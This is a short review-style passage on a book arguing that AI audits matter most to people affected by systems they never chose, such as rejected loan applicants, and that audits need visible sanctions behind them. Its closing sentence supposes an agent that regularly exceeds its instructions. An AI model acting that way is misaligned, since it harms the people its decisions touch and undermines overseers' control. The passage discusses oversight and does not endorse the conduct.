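*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that audits matter most to people who never chose to use an AI system. A company that buys an agent can test it, negotiate a contract or go elsewhere. Someone whose loan application the agent rejects can do none of these things and may not know that an agent was involved. Such people can't judge each system, so they have to rely on institutions to oversee AI effectively. Knowles and Richards want developers to keep documents that outsiders can audit, and regulators to punish violations visibly,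 because people stop believing in rules that nobody enforces.

Knowles and Richards may be too confident that visible rules would earn the public's trust, since people also distrust institutions for reasons unrelated to AI. More seriously, a regulator can look effective without being so, as the Boeing 737 Max crashes showed. But they are right that audits need to be backed by sanctions. If an auditor finds that an agent regularly exceeds its instructions and the company sells it anyway, the audit doesn't protect the person whose loan the agent rejects.
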